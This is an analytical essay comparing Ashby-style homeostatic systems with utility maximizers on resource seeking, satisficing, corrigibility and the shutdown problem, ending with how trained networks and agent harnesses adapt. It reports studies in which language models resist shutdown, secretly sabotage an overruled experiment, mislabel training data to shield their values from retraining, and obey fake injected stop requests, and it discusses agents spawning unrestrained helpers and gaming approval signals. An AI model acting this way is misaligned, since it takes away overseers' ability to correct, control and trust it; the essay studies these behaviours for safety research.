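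Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a similar conclusion about horizons using Aristotle's distinction between what is necessary in itself and what is necessary only for some end, as bricks and beams are for a house. Fourie treats an AI system as an artefact whose end comes from its makers and users. If the makers impose an end that takes a long time to achieve where resources are scarce, gathering resources can become necessary for that end, whether or not anybody intended it. Fourie concludes that people should expect such tendencies and manage them, rather than try to remove them like software bugs. One measure Fourie suggests is shortening planning horizons.

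A reserve isn't necessary, since more than a third of systems without one still last 100 steps, but it makes success more likely. Whether an agent acquires one depends on how much it must give up to get it and whether it can foresee the benefit. Fourie allows that some behaviour of this kind arises from unplanned interactions among training, users and surroundings. But the account focuses on the goal and contains little about the process that pursues it, which is where the homeostat and the planner differ.

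A homeostat does nothing about the 1 per cent risk, because no variable has reached a critical state. But an ultrastable system can still end up holding reserves. Suppose it survives its failures and has two workable configurations, one of which happens to maintain a reserve. After each failure it is equally likely to land on either. The configuration without the reserve lasts 100 steps on average, and the one with the reserve lasts 1,000. Over a long period the system will spend 1,000/1,100 of its time, or 91 per cent, in the configuration with the reserve. According to Ashby, random disturbances eliminate fragile configurations in this way. An observer who arrived late would probably see the system keeping a reserve and might conclude that it had planned to.

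Animals with bounded needs can still stockpile resources. A squirrel can eat only so much in a day, but it buries nuts for the winter. Experiments on artificial homeostatic agents provide little evidence about whether they would do the same. Those described earlier mostly measured whether agents kept a variable near its target, not whether they gathered more than they currently needed. A direct test would let an agent store food outside its body and interrupt the supply at random. If the incentive works as the squirrel example suggests, the store should grow when the experimenters lengthen the agent's horizon or make hunger fatal, and shrink when they make storage harder.

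### A helper without the same restraint

An agent that stops because further effort is unpleasant might find a way to avoid the effort. One commenter on Pihlakas's article imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also "lazy", because every thought and action is slightly unpleasant for it. It would not build a fortress round the bin to make its goal only slightly more likely to be met. But it could rent a server, copy its own program and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work without rest to protect the paperclips, with almost no effort from the original. Having several objectives would not prevent this, since the agent could pursue the others while the copy built the fortress.

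Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but said that homeostatic goals are one necessary condition for safety and were never meant to be sufficient. He also disputed the assumption that the helper uses no resources, and said that the original agent should be responsible for whatever its helper does. A properly built helper, he argued, would share the main agent's other objectives and would apply diminishing returns to walls, as to anything else. He also said that whoever ordered the paperclips presumably means to take them away, so the agent needn't keep exactly 100 in the bin forever.

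In the reserve example, a planner with a penalty of 0.01 for each reserve stops at two, with a 0.990 chance of success. A perfect helper could add only the remaining 0.010, so the planner will build one only if the penalty for doing so is smaller than that. The lazy agent builds its helper because it is penalized only for its own effort. If it were also penalized for resources that anyone else used on its behalf, the fortress would count against the plan. Pihlakas's reply about responsibility amounts to a similar requirement, but it describes what a good agent should care about without showing how to train one.

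Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the related assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater capability helps with nearly any goal. One reason for doubt is that the agent would need to know that the stronger system would keep its goal, and people have not solved that problem for the systems they build. The commenter's agent avoids the difficulty by deleting one block of code. A trained network usually has no such block, because whatever restrains it is spread over its weights. A copy without the restraint might therefore differ in other ways too. That possibility makes the helper riskier for the agent, though an agent that considered only its immediate target might not notice.

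### How many responses a regulator needs

Even a regulator that never builds a helper needs some means of control. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he imagined a table with a row for each possible disturbance and a column for each response. The regulator sees the disturbance and chooses a column, and the entry in the table is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so with any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. If there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the regulator then can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. In logarithms, which Ashby called variety,

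variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

The proof is that a regulator with *R* responses to *D* disturbances must use the same response for at least *D*/*R* disturbances, and by assumption these all have different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, there are at least three outcomes. The regulator needs nine responses if only one outcome is acceptable, but three may be enough if three outcomes are acceptable, depending on the table.

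The law gives some support to the idea that regulation favours having more options. A system that faces more kinds of disturbance needs more kinds of response, and a reserve makes additional responses possible. But Ashby's regulator needs only enough options to deal with its disturbances. In the example with one acceptable outcome, a tenth response would add nothing, and wider limits reduce the number needed. Turner and colleagues' measure of power differs because it averages over many goals, rather than using a single goal as Ashby does, and an additional option is nearly always the best one for some of them.

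The law also doesn't imply that a regulator will try to get more responses. It is a condition for successful regulation, and a system without enough responses may fail. The homeostat, for example, can't add to the settings that Ashby gave it.

A planner with too few responses can also reduce the disturbances. Insulation does this harmlessly by making many outdoor temperatures lead to nearly the same indoor temperature. This breaks Ashby's assumption about the columns and lets the heater manage with fewer settings. But people also cause disturbances. If a system has to keep a room at 20 degrees and someone keeps opening the window, locking the window works as well as a bigger heater would. A capable regulator would gain more from controlling people when the limits are narrower and the people are less predictable.

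### Aiming at a range

Several designs are meant to avoid the pressure to maximize. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a human worker's. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can then be more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If disastrous actions have a total base probability of one in a million and *q* is 1 per cent, the quantilizer takes one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, whereas a maximizer might take one every time.

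This guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens over many decisions. After 10,000 independent choices at the maximum risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent. Turner and Tadepalli proved that quantilizers also tend to favour larger sets of outcomes, but their result assumes that the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. A base distribution modelled on cautious people would give very little weight to seizing resources, so the proof does not show that a quantilizer based on it would seek power.

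*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an agent whose goal is a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration set. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent does not combine fruit and money into a single score, and it has no reason to prefer one acceptable result to another.

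With a single quantity, it works roughly as follows:

1. The agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach after each action.
2. It selects one action freely, possibly on grounds of safety.
3. If that action would push the expected total out of the acceptable range, the agent finds another that would push it the opposite way, and chooses between them at random with probabilities that bring the average back into the range.
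4. It then works out a new range for the next step.

The guarantee covers only the average. If one action leads to 14 cups of tea and another to 6, the agent can meet a target of 10 by tossing a coin to choose between them, although it will never make 10 cups. This would be a serious fault for an essential variable, because an average within the limits does not help an animal that is too hot half the time and too cold the other half. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions with less variation. Their method can also set targets for the probabilities of events, so a designer could specify a 90 to 95 per cent chance of staying within the limits.

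That instruction seems to answer Bostrom's objection, since the agent has no reason to raise its chance from 95 to 99.99 per cent. In the reserve example, one reserve gives a chance of 0.905 over 100 steps, and the agent can stop there. The required chance still matters, because an agent that had to reach only 0.35 would need no reserve.

An upper bound does not rule out the tireless helper, because the agent can average here too. Launching the helper every time would make success almost certain and overshoot the range. But if the agent launched it nine times out of ten and otherwise did nothing, its overall chance of success would be 0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.366, or about 0.94, which is within the range. The range permits both this plan and buying a battery, so the agent's choice depends on the other criteria it uses in step 2, and most of the safety has to come from them.

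One such criterion is disordering potential, which Dima and colleagues use to measure how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. When each action has only one possible result, disordering potential equals the logarithm of the number of sequences of events the agent could bring about. A state with eight possible futures has a potential of log 8, or 2.08, and a state with only one has a potential of 0. An agent that tends to avoid high values will usually avoid gaining many options, which is the opposite of the tendency Turner and colleagues described.

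This safeguard can conflict with the law of requisite variety, because a regulator that has given up too many options may have no response to a new disturbance. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria completely, partly because they want to avoid extreme optimization. They propose that the agent choose at random, with a bias towards safer actions. Their algorithm also needs an accurate model of a finite environment in which no state recurs. They report encouraging early results for versions that learn, but only with a single quantity.

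A range must also be within reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines a simple learner that has to choose repeatedly among several actions with uncertain rewards. It values each action by

(share of past trials) × (average reward − satisfaction level).

Suppose the learner has used action A in 80 per cent of trials, with an average reward of 0.5, and action B in 20 per cent, with an average of 0.4. If the satisfaction level is 0.4, A has a value of 0.08 and B has a value of 0, so the learner stays with A. If the level is 0.6, the values are −0.08 and −0.04, so it switches to B, the action it has tried less. The learner never stops exploring if no action can reach the satisfaction level.

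An ultrastable system also keeps changing configuration when none of its configurations avoids the critical states. In a homeostat, the switches keep stepping. A more capable agent with an unattainable target would also keep trying things, and if it had already tried everything within its present means, the only actions left to try would be ones that required greater means.

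## Would a system that defends its variables accept correction?

An agent with a bounded goal can still have a reason to resist its operators, because they might switch it off or change it before it reaches the goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to build an agent without that reason. They called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures, such as an off switch, when they break, or at least reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

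### The shutdown problem

To study a small part of this, Soares and colleagues imagined an expected utility maximizer with a shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
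4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach, giving the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose normal operation has a utility of 10, shutting down after a press has a utility of 4, and there is an even chance that somebody will press the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 7. If the agent can disable the button in a way that lowers its utility by 1, it gets 9, so it does. If the utility of shutting down is raised to 15, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 12.5, but making sure that somebody presses it gives the agent 15. Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that people would shut it down.

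A payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only while normal operation is worth exactly 10. If the agent's prospects improve, it again has a reason to protect itself. Penalties for deception don't solve the problem, because the agent would still gain by finding a way to influence its programmers that the penalties don't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve it either. An agent that must maximize people's inner satisfaction, and find out what satisfies them, might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist being turned off when its programmers objected.

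### Why compensation falls short

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed adjusting the payoff automatically. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction,

f = E[normal utility | not pressed] − E[shutdown utility | pressed].

The agent then expects the same utility whether or not anybody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that it will shut down on command and won't give up the smallest amount of utility to change the chance of a press. But they found two serious faults.

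Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. Leaving out the code that stops the machines on command would raise its normal utility by 1 but lower its shutdown utility by 100. The correction then rises by 101, so the agent is 1 unit better off even if somebody presses the button. It therefore leaves out the code, which violates the fourth requirement.

The correction also rewards the agent for avoiding bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin landed heads, which is worth 10, and the correction would raise the utility of the pressed case to 10 as well. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10,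 so the agent builds it, even though this causes its own shutdown half the time.

### Thornley's theorems

These results concern agents that maximize expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. The first is about an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences.

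The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of these pairs, because adding a single fact to either run in a tied pair makes the agent prefer that run. In the other 30 or more pairs, it prefers one run to the other.

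The third theorem shows that patient agents may interfere with the button even when doing so takes a lot of time and effort. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today to find three more next week. If it would also rather be running next week than shut down, transitivity implies that it will give up today's fact to stay running and find the extra three. More patient agents will sacrifice more, but patience is also part of what makes an agent useful. Developers could try to train agents to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough, because "button manipulation" is a complicated concept and nobody can yet reliably predict what a trained system will do.

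He proposes giving up completeness instead, so that the agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. It might prefer finding five facts in ten days to finding four, but no number of facts would make it prefer a twenty-day run to a ten-day one. It would therefore have no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer run. Incomplete preferences expose some agents to money pumps, though an agent that makes a plan and keeps to it can avoid them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the same problem with a person who communicates preferences, including a shutdown instruction, to a machine that can block or cause its own shutdown.

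*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested Thornley's proposal by training simple agents that collected coins on a grid and could delay their own shutdown. The agents learned to divide their choices almost evenly between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up coins it could have collected. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, the agent still picks the short run half the time and averages 50.5 coins, when always picking the long run would yield 100.

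Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the effect of asking an agent to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a request to shut down could convince an agent that continuing would be harmful. This works if the agent treats its operators' wishes as evidence about what it should do. The agent that drugs people to satisfy them doesn't treat wishes this way, so it could fully understand the request and still resist.

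### A correction that the machine cancels

The homeostat has no preferences about its button, so these theorems don't apply to it. Ashby did not discuss how operators might correct or shut down an ultrastable machine, but an answer can be inferred from his experiments. In some of them he reversed a connection by hand and the machine's switches compensated. A model with one variable is enough to show what this implies for correction:

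dx/dt = a·b·x.

Here x is the deviation of a magnet from its centre, the machine sets a, and the operator sets b. The deviation shrinks toward zero if ab is negative and grows if ab is positive. Suppose the critical states are x = 10 and x = −10, and at first a = −1 and b = 1.

If the operator changes b to 2 or to 0.5, the magnet returns to the centre faster or more slowly, but x stays within its limits, so the machine leaves a alone and the correction stands. If the operator changes b to −1, ab becomes positive. A deviation of 0.1 then grows to 10 in about 4.6 units of time, and the machine begins to change a. Once it reaches a positive value of a, ab is negative again, x returns to the centre, and the machine has cancelled the correction. It has no information about the operator, so it would respond in the same way to a broken wire. If all its values of a were negative, it couldn't cancel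 the correction, but it would keep changing a for as long as the correction lasted.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, an operator who wants x to grow has lost control of x, even though the lever for b still works. A single magnet and a switch are enough to cause this, which fits the paper's claim that people can lose control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence. The paper adds that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. This operator, for example, can still cut the power or move the critical states.

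Moving the critical states redirects the machine, as in Ashby's examples. The machine does not resist the change, because no part of it stores or protects the old limits. But the new limits must be achievable. With limits of 15 and 20, every setting in this model eventually moves x out of range unless a or b is exactly zero, so the search would never end.

Punishment is another way to correct the machine. Ashby trained the homeostat by forcing a magnet to an extreme position, relying on the same search that cancels a reversed connection. The search worked in his favour because the punishment stopped only when the machine gave the response he wanted. A machine with more ways to act might also stop the punishment by blocking the trainer. If 10 of its settings stop the punishment through compliance and 30 through blocking, a blind search is three times as likely to end in blocking as in compliance.

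### Switching off a bounded agent

A homeostat does not react when its power is cut, because its switches lose power at the same moment. Ashby counted the inability to avoid sudden lethal changes as a weakness, but here it helps an operator who wants to shut the machine down.

A slow shutdown could give the machine time to find a configuration that prevents it. Suppose a machine regulates its supply voltage, which falls steadily from 100 per cent to zero over a minute, and it starts trying new configurations at 80 per cent. At three seconds per trial, it has time for 16 trials before the power is gone. If one configuration in fifty would stop the voltage from falling, the chance of finding one is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent. If the machine found one, it would keep it, and an observer might conclude that the machine wanted to stay on.

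Pihlakas expects homeostatic agents to be naturally corrigible and interruptible, because they are not maximizing a single goal that shutdown would threaten. He is largely right about purely reactive systems, as long as the approach of shutdown does not disturb a regulated variable, but the claim is much less secure for systems that plan. A planner might have to keep a house between 18 and 22 degrees, with a utility equal to the share of the next 24 hours that the house spends in that range. On a winter night, the house would stay warm enough for three hours after shutdown and be too cold for the other 21. Shutdown would reduce the planner's utility from nearly 1 to 0.125, so the planner has a reason to resist it if its model includes the off switch. The planner would lose nothing in mild weather, or if the operators had a replacement controller ready and its model included the replacement.

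An agent rewarded for reducing its drive may change its preference about shutdown from one moment to the next. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that shutdown ends its rewards, so that shutting down is worth 0. With a drive of 6 and the fastest recovery path from the earlier example, continuing is worth 5.80. Once the agent reaches its set point, its drive can only rise. If it expects a drive of 2 at every later step, continuing is worth −2. A perfect maximizer of this reward would therefore resist shutdown when its drive was high and seek it when it had reached its set point.

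Pihlakas's own formula gives only penalties. If shutdown ends the penalties, the agent has an incentive to cause its own shutdown, just as a penalized agent may do better by dying. This violates the third requirement. If deviations still count after shutdown, the agent is in the same position as the heating planner.

A bounded goal helps in one respect, because it limits what the agent can gain by resisting correction. The heating planner could gain at most 0.875, so a penalty of 1 for interfering with the switch would deter it. No fixed penalty would be enough if the gains could grow without limit. But the designers would still have to define interference, and the planner might find a way to interfere that their definition missed.

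### Operator approval as an essential variable

A designer might try to make accepting correction part of a system's goal by treating operator approval as an essential variable. The system would change its configuration whenever approval fell below a limit. Ignoring a request to stop would lower approval, and the system would then try new configurations until the operator was satisfied, much as in Ashby's training experiment.

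But the machine can respond only to a signal of approval, such as a rating or a button press. Ashby mentions an experiment on thirsty dogs with an opening in the gullet that kept water from reaching the stomach. The dogs drank roughly as much as they needed and then stopped, although they were still short of water. Their drinking depended on a signal that normally goes with relief from thirst. A system that regulates approval could likewise settle into a configuration that keeps ratings high while the operator knows less, or one that prevents bad ratings from arriving.

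Raising the operator's standard can make a blind search more likely to end in a false solution, a configuration that keeps the signal high without satisfying the operator. Suppose five of a system's configurations satisfy the operator and another five are false solutions. The search is equally likely to end in either group. If the standard rises so that only one configuration satisfies the operator, five of the six that end the search are false solutions. A planner could look for false solutions deliberately, and would choose one if it were easier than doing the job well. An operator who relied on the same ratings would lose a further part of control, since Chin and colleagues say control requires accurate sensing. Using several independent signals, some of them out of the system's reach, would make false solutions rarer but would not rule them out.

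### Language-model agents that are told to stop

Shard theory implies that a trained agent need not have any general attitude to shutdown. This is an inference from the theory, not a published prediction. Training rewards a language-model agent for finishing tasks and for following instructions, and these tendencies conflict when it is asked to stop halfway through a task. In the simple bidding model, suppose instruction-following adds 5 to the score for stopping and the unfinished task adds 2 to the score for continuing. The agent then stops with a probability of 95 per cent. If the request looks suspicious and instruction-following adds only 3, the probability falls to 73 per cent. Under the theory, compliance should therefore vary with the wording of the request, its apparent source and the state of the task.

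In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2 per cent.

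Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attribute the results to confusion over conflicting instructions. When they told three models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the models, the opposite of what one would expect from agents trying to preserve themselves. But ambiguity may not explain everything. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that models resisted more when Schlatter and colleagues moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put the most important instructions. It also warns that the scenarios are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often models resist shutdown in real use.

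In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on seven newer models. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of software work and gave the models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with developers. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks. Its last column shows how often a model wrongly obeyed a fake request hidden in the data it was reading, in a separate test where it had no way to check who sent the request.

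| Model | Failed to comply, with a way to check (%) | Failed to comply, without one (%) | Fake requests obeyed (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Much of the apparent resistance came from doubt about who was asking. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the real requests to stop when it couldn't check them, and none when it could. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped for real requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones. Some refusals are harder to excuse, because 61 per cent of the failures in the developer conversations came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

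The models' stated reasons mostly concerned the task or the request. In the developer conversations, they explained about a quarter of their failures to comply by saying that the task came first. After a warning that its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models complied most readily when the message said somebody had cancelled the task. This is what one would expect from models attached to finishing the task, but not from models with a general desire to keep running. A utility maximizer whose only goal was the task might behave the same way, so this result alone does not distinguish that account from shard theory. The large differences between settings fit shard theory better. For example, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of the programming trials and 11.7 per cent of the command-line trials.

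Biyani and colleagues note that their test would give a perfect score to an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. The test therefore cannot show whether agents act in advance to avoid shutdown, which is the utility account's most worrying prediction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) comes closer to testing this. In one of its simulations, an agent at an AI laboratory objected to an experiment, and the project's leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Most of the other eleven models sometimes interfered openly, but only one did so in secret, in a single run.

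In another test, models had to label records in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds. When the instructions said that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 per cent of cases. One of them, Opus 4.8, gave the wrong label in 74 per cent of cases under those instructions, but in only 3 per cent when the instructions said that the other label would have that effect. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and chose ones involving values that Claude models tend to defend, so these figures do not estimate how often models do this in ordinary use.

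Soares and colleagues predicted that agents would try to protect their goals from modification, and the labelling results look like a limited case of this. The models seem to have chosen labels based on what the labels would lead to, which an ultrastable system cannot do. But they defended particular values when a case involved them, rather than a single goal in every situation, and a stricter definition of the labels cut one model's error rate from 86 to 7 per cent. This evidence favours a mixture of shard theory and planning, in which the situation determines which values are active and the model then considers how its actions would affect them.

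## Do trained networks behave like ultrastable systems?

The homeostat can cancel an operator's correction because its switches keep working as long as it has power. Developers usually freeze a network's weights before releasing it, so a released network has nothing like those switches. If anything in an AI agent does their job, it must be the training process, the growing text of a conversation, or a program outside the network that rewrites the agent's instructions.

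### Blind jumps and gradient descent

Gradient descent reduces a number called the loss, which is lower when the network does better. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)². The weight starts at 0, and any value within 0.5 of 3 is good enough. At each step, gradient descent moves the weight against the slope of the loss, 2(*w* − 3). With a step size of 0.1, the distance from 3 shrinks by a fifth each time, from 3 to 2.4 to 1.92 and so on. The weight is good enough after nine steps. An ultrastable system that drew values at random between −10 and 10 would need 20 trials on average.

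The difference grows quickly with the number of weights. If ten weights each had to come within 0.5 of their best value, gradient descent could still finish in nine steps, because it moves them all in the right direction at once. A blind search that had to get all ten right in the same trial would take about ten trillion trials. Real losses are much less regular than this one, and the slope only gives the direction for a small step, so gradient descent can settle on poor weights. But every step uses information about the slope that the homeostat doesn't have.

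Ashby's system changes its parameters only when it reaches a critical state, whereas gradient descent normally changes the weights after every batch of examples, even if the network is already doing well. Reinforcement learning can also stall where the homeostat would keep searching. If a robot fails at a task every time, its network learns to predict no reward, so another failure produces no prediction error and the weights don't change.

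Gradient descent also doesn't stop when the result is good enough. In the example, it continues after the ninth step and brings the weight within 0.01 of the best value by the 26th. A developer could easily change this by making the training program skip the update whenever the weight is within 0.5 of 3, which would leave the weight at about 2.6. The perceptron, a simple neural network from the 1950s, uses a similar rule and changes its weights only after a wrong answer. Like Bersini's learning agent, it combines Ashby's kind of target with an informed search.

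The period after release matters most for safety. The homeostat has no separate training period, whereas most networks stop learning when developers freeze their weights. Some keep learning, as the heating controller in the Indiana house did. Companies also retrain models when performance drops, but then the people who notice the drop and order the retraining are part of the feedback.

### Three places for a second feedback

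The table puts the same four questions to Ashby's system and to the three places where an AI agent might have a second feedback.

| | Ashby's system | Training | A conversation | A program that edits the agent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change? | A critical state | Usually every batch of examples | Every new message or result | Whatever the designer chooses, such as repeated test failures |
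| Is the direction informed? | No | Yes, by the slope of the loss | Yes, by the content of the text | Usually, by the model's own diagnosis |
| Does it stop at success? | Yes | Not usually | No, because the text keeps growing | If the designer makes it stop |
| Does it continue after release? | Yes | Usually not | Until the conversation ends | Yes |

During a conversation with a language model, the text changes but the weights stay fixed. The text is hard to classify in Ashby's terms. It is part of the state because it records what has happened, but an instruction near the beginning also affects how the model responds to everything that follows, much as a parameter does.

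*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence about how a transformer, the network design behind most language models, keeps to a goal over a long text. A transformer processes text in layers, and information formed in the upper layers at one word has few layers left in which to influence the words that follow. The researchers therefore propose that the model works out its goal again at each step instead of carrying it forward. On this account, it works out the goal from the task description and its progress from the text so far, then chooses its next action by comparing the two. To test this, they controlled what certain components, which they call goal heads, read from the task description while the model was in the middle of one sub-goal, and the model switched to another.

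If this account is right, a conversation has no separate setting that a failure could change. A model may well try something else after an error message, but it does so because the message is now part of the text. Correction then depends on whether the signs of failure influence the model's output more than the rest of the text does.

A conversation can also settle into a pattern without any test of success. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied open-ended discussions between models and looked for stable sets of behaviours that discussions reach whatever their topic. A discussion that has settled in this way resembles a homeostat at rest, and is what we would expect from Ashby's broad claim that systems move towards equilibrium. However, an ultrastable system leaves any equilibrium that puts its essential variables outside their limits,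 while two models can stay in a useless one for as long as the discussion continues.

The third possibility is a program around the model, often called a harness. It gives the model tools, stores notes between steps, and can edit the instructions that the model reads. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) analyses a system of this type, in which one model divides up a task and others carry out the parts. Their weights are frozen, so they adapt by editing two stores of notes. The analysis assumes that each round of editing removes some of the existing error and adds some new error, because the models save wrong notes that nobody has screened. In the simplest case the average error *V* follows

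*V*(next) = (1 − γ)*V* + ν,

where γ is the share of the error that an edit removes and ν is the error it adds. (This γ has nothing to do with discounting.) The error settles at ν/γ. If each edit removes a fifth of the error and adds 0.05, an error of 1 falls to 0.85, then to 0.73, and eventually to 0.25, where it stays however long the agents run.

Ashby's rule would avoid part of this problem, because a program that edited its notes only after a failure would stop adding errors once the agents were working well. But it would keep any wrong note that had not yet caused a failure, as the homeostat keeps a poor setting that happens to be stable.

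### Agent Cybernetics

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) applies ultrastability directly to agents of this type, in an approach called Agent Cybernetics. It mainly addresses goal drift, in which an agent working on a long task gradually stops pursuing what it was asked to do. As error messages and partial results pile up, the original request becomes a shrinking part of the text, and a coding agent may end up trying only to make the current block of code run.

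The proposed design has two loops. For a coding agent, the fast loop puts a checklist back into the text every 20 to 50 steps. The checklist contains the original specification, the finished items, the pending items and the requirements that the code currently breaks. If the number of broken requirements doesn't fall over several consecutive checks, the slow loop takes over and either reformulates the goal or calls in a person.

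This comes closer to Ashby's design than training does. The slow loop runs only after sustained failure, and it keeps operating after release. Its search is much less blind than the homeostat's, because the harness also requires the model to diagnose a failed test before editing anything.

Wang and colleagues change one part of the theory, though. In their description of ultrastability, the slow loop revises the acceptable range, whereas in Ashby's system the range stays fixed and the slow loop changes the configuration. Suppose an agent has to write a program that answers within 100 milliseconds, and its best attempt takes 140. An agent built like Ashby's system would try other designs until one was fast enough, but one that could revise its own limits might raise the limit to 150 milliseconds so that its existing program met the requirement.

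Somebody may need to revise the limits, because some specifications are impossible to meet and a homeostat with unreachable limits would search forever. Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent may lose its objective if it mixes routine upkeep of a goal with revision of the goal. But in their slow loop, rewriting the goal and asking a person are options of the same kind, even though they are very different for corrigibility. It would be safer to let the program freely change its plans, tools and instructions but let only people change the limits.

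The paper presents a framework and recommendations rather than an experimental study. It draws six principles from cybernetics and applies them to writing code, operating a computer and automated research. The figure of 20 to 50 steps is a suggestion, and it would be easy to test by giving the same long tasks to agents that are shown the checklist often, seldom or never.

### Robots with swapped sensors

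Experiments on small networks have tested the mechanism more directly. A robot with a light sensor on each side can approach a lamp by turning towards the side with the stronger signal. If somebody swaps the sensors, the same rule turns it away from the lamp, which is the same problem as the reversed ailerons.

Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), gave simulated robots a second feedback loop inside their neural networks. Each artificial neuron had a range of acceptable activity, and its connections stayed much the same until its activity left that range, when they began to change. An evolutionary procedure selected robots that could approach one light after another over a long period while keeping their neurons within bounds. Eduardo Izquierdo, Miguel Aguilera and Randall Beer later analysed ultrastability in small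 recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another.

Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. At first they could no longer approach the lights, but changes in their connections eventually restored the behaviour. The selection procedure had rewarded approaching lights with normal vision, so the robots were adapting to a change they had not met before. This process is also closer to Ashby's ultrastability than gradient descent is, because the neurons received no information about the lights or the swap, only about whether their own activity was in range.

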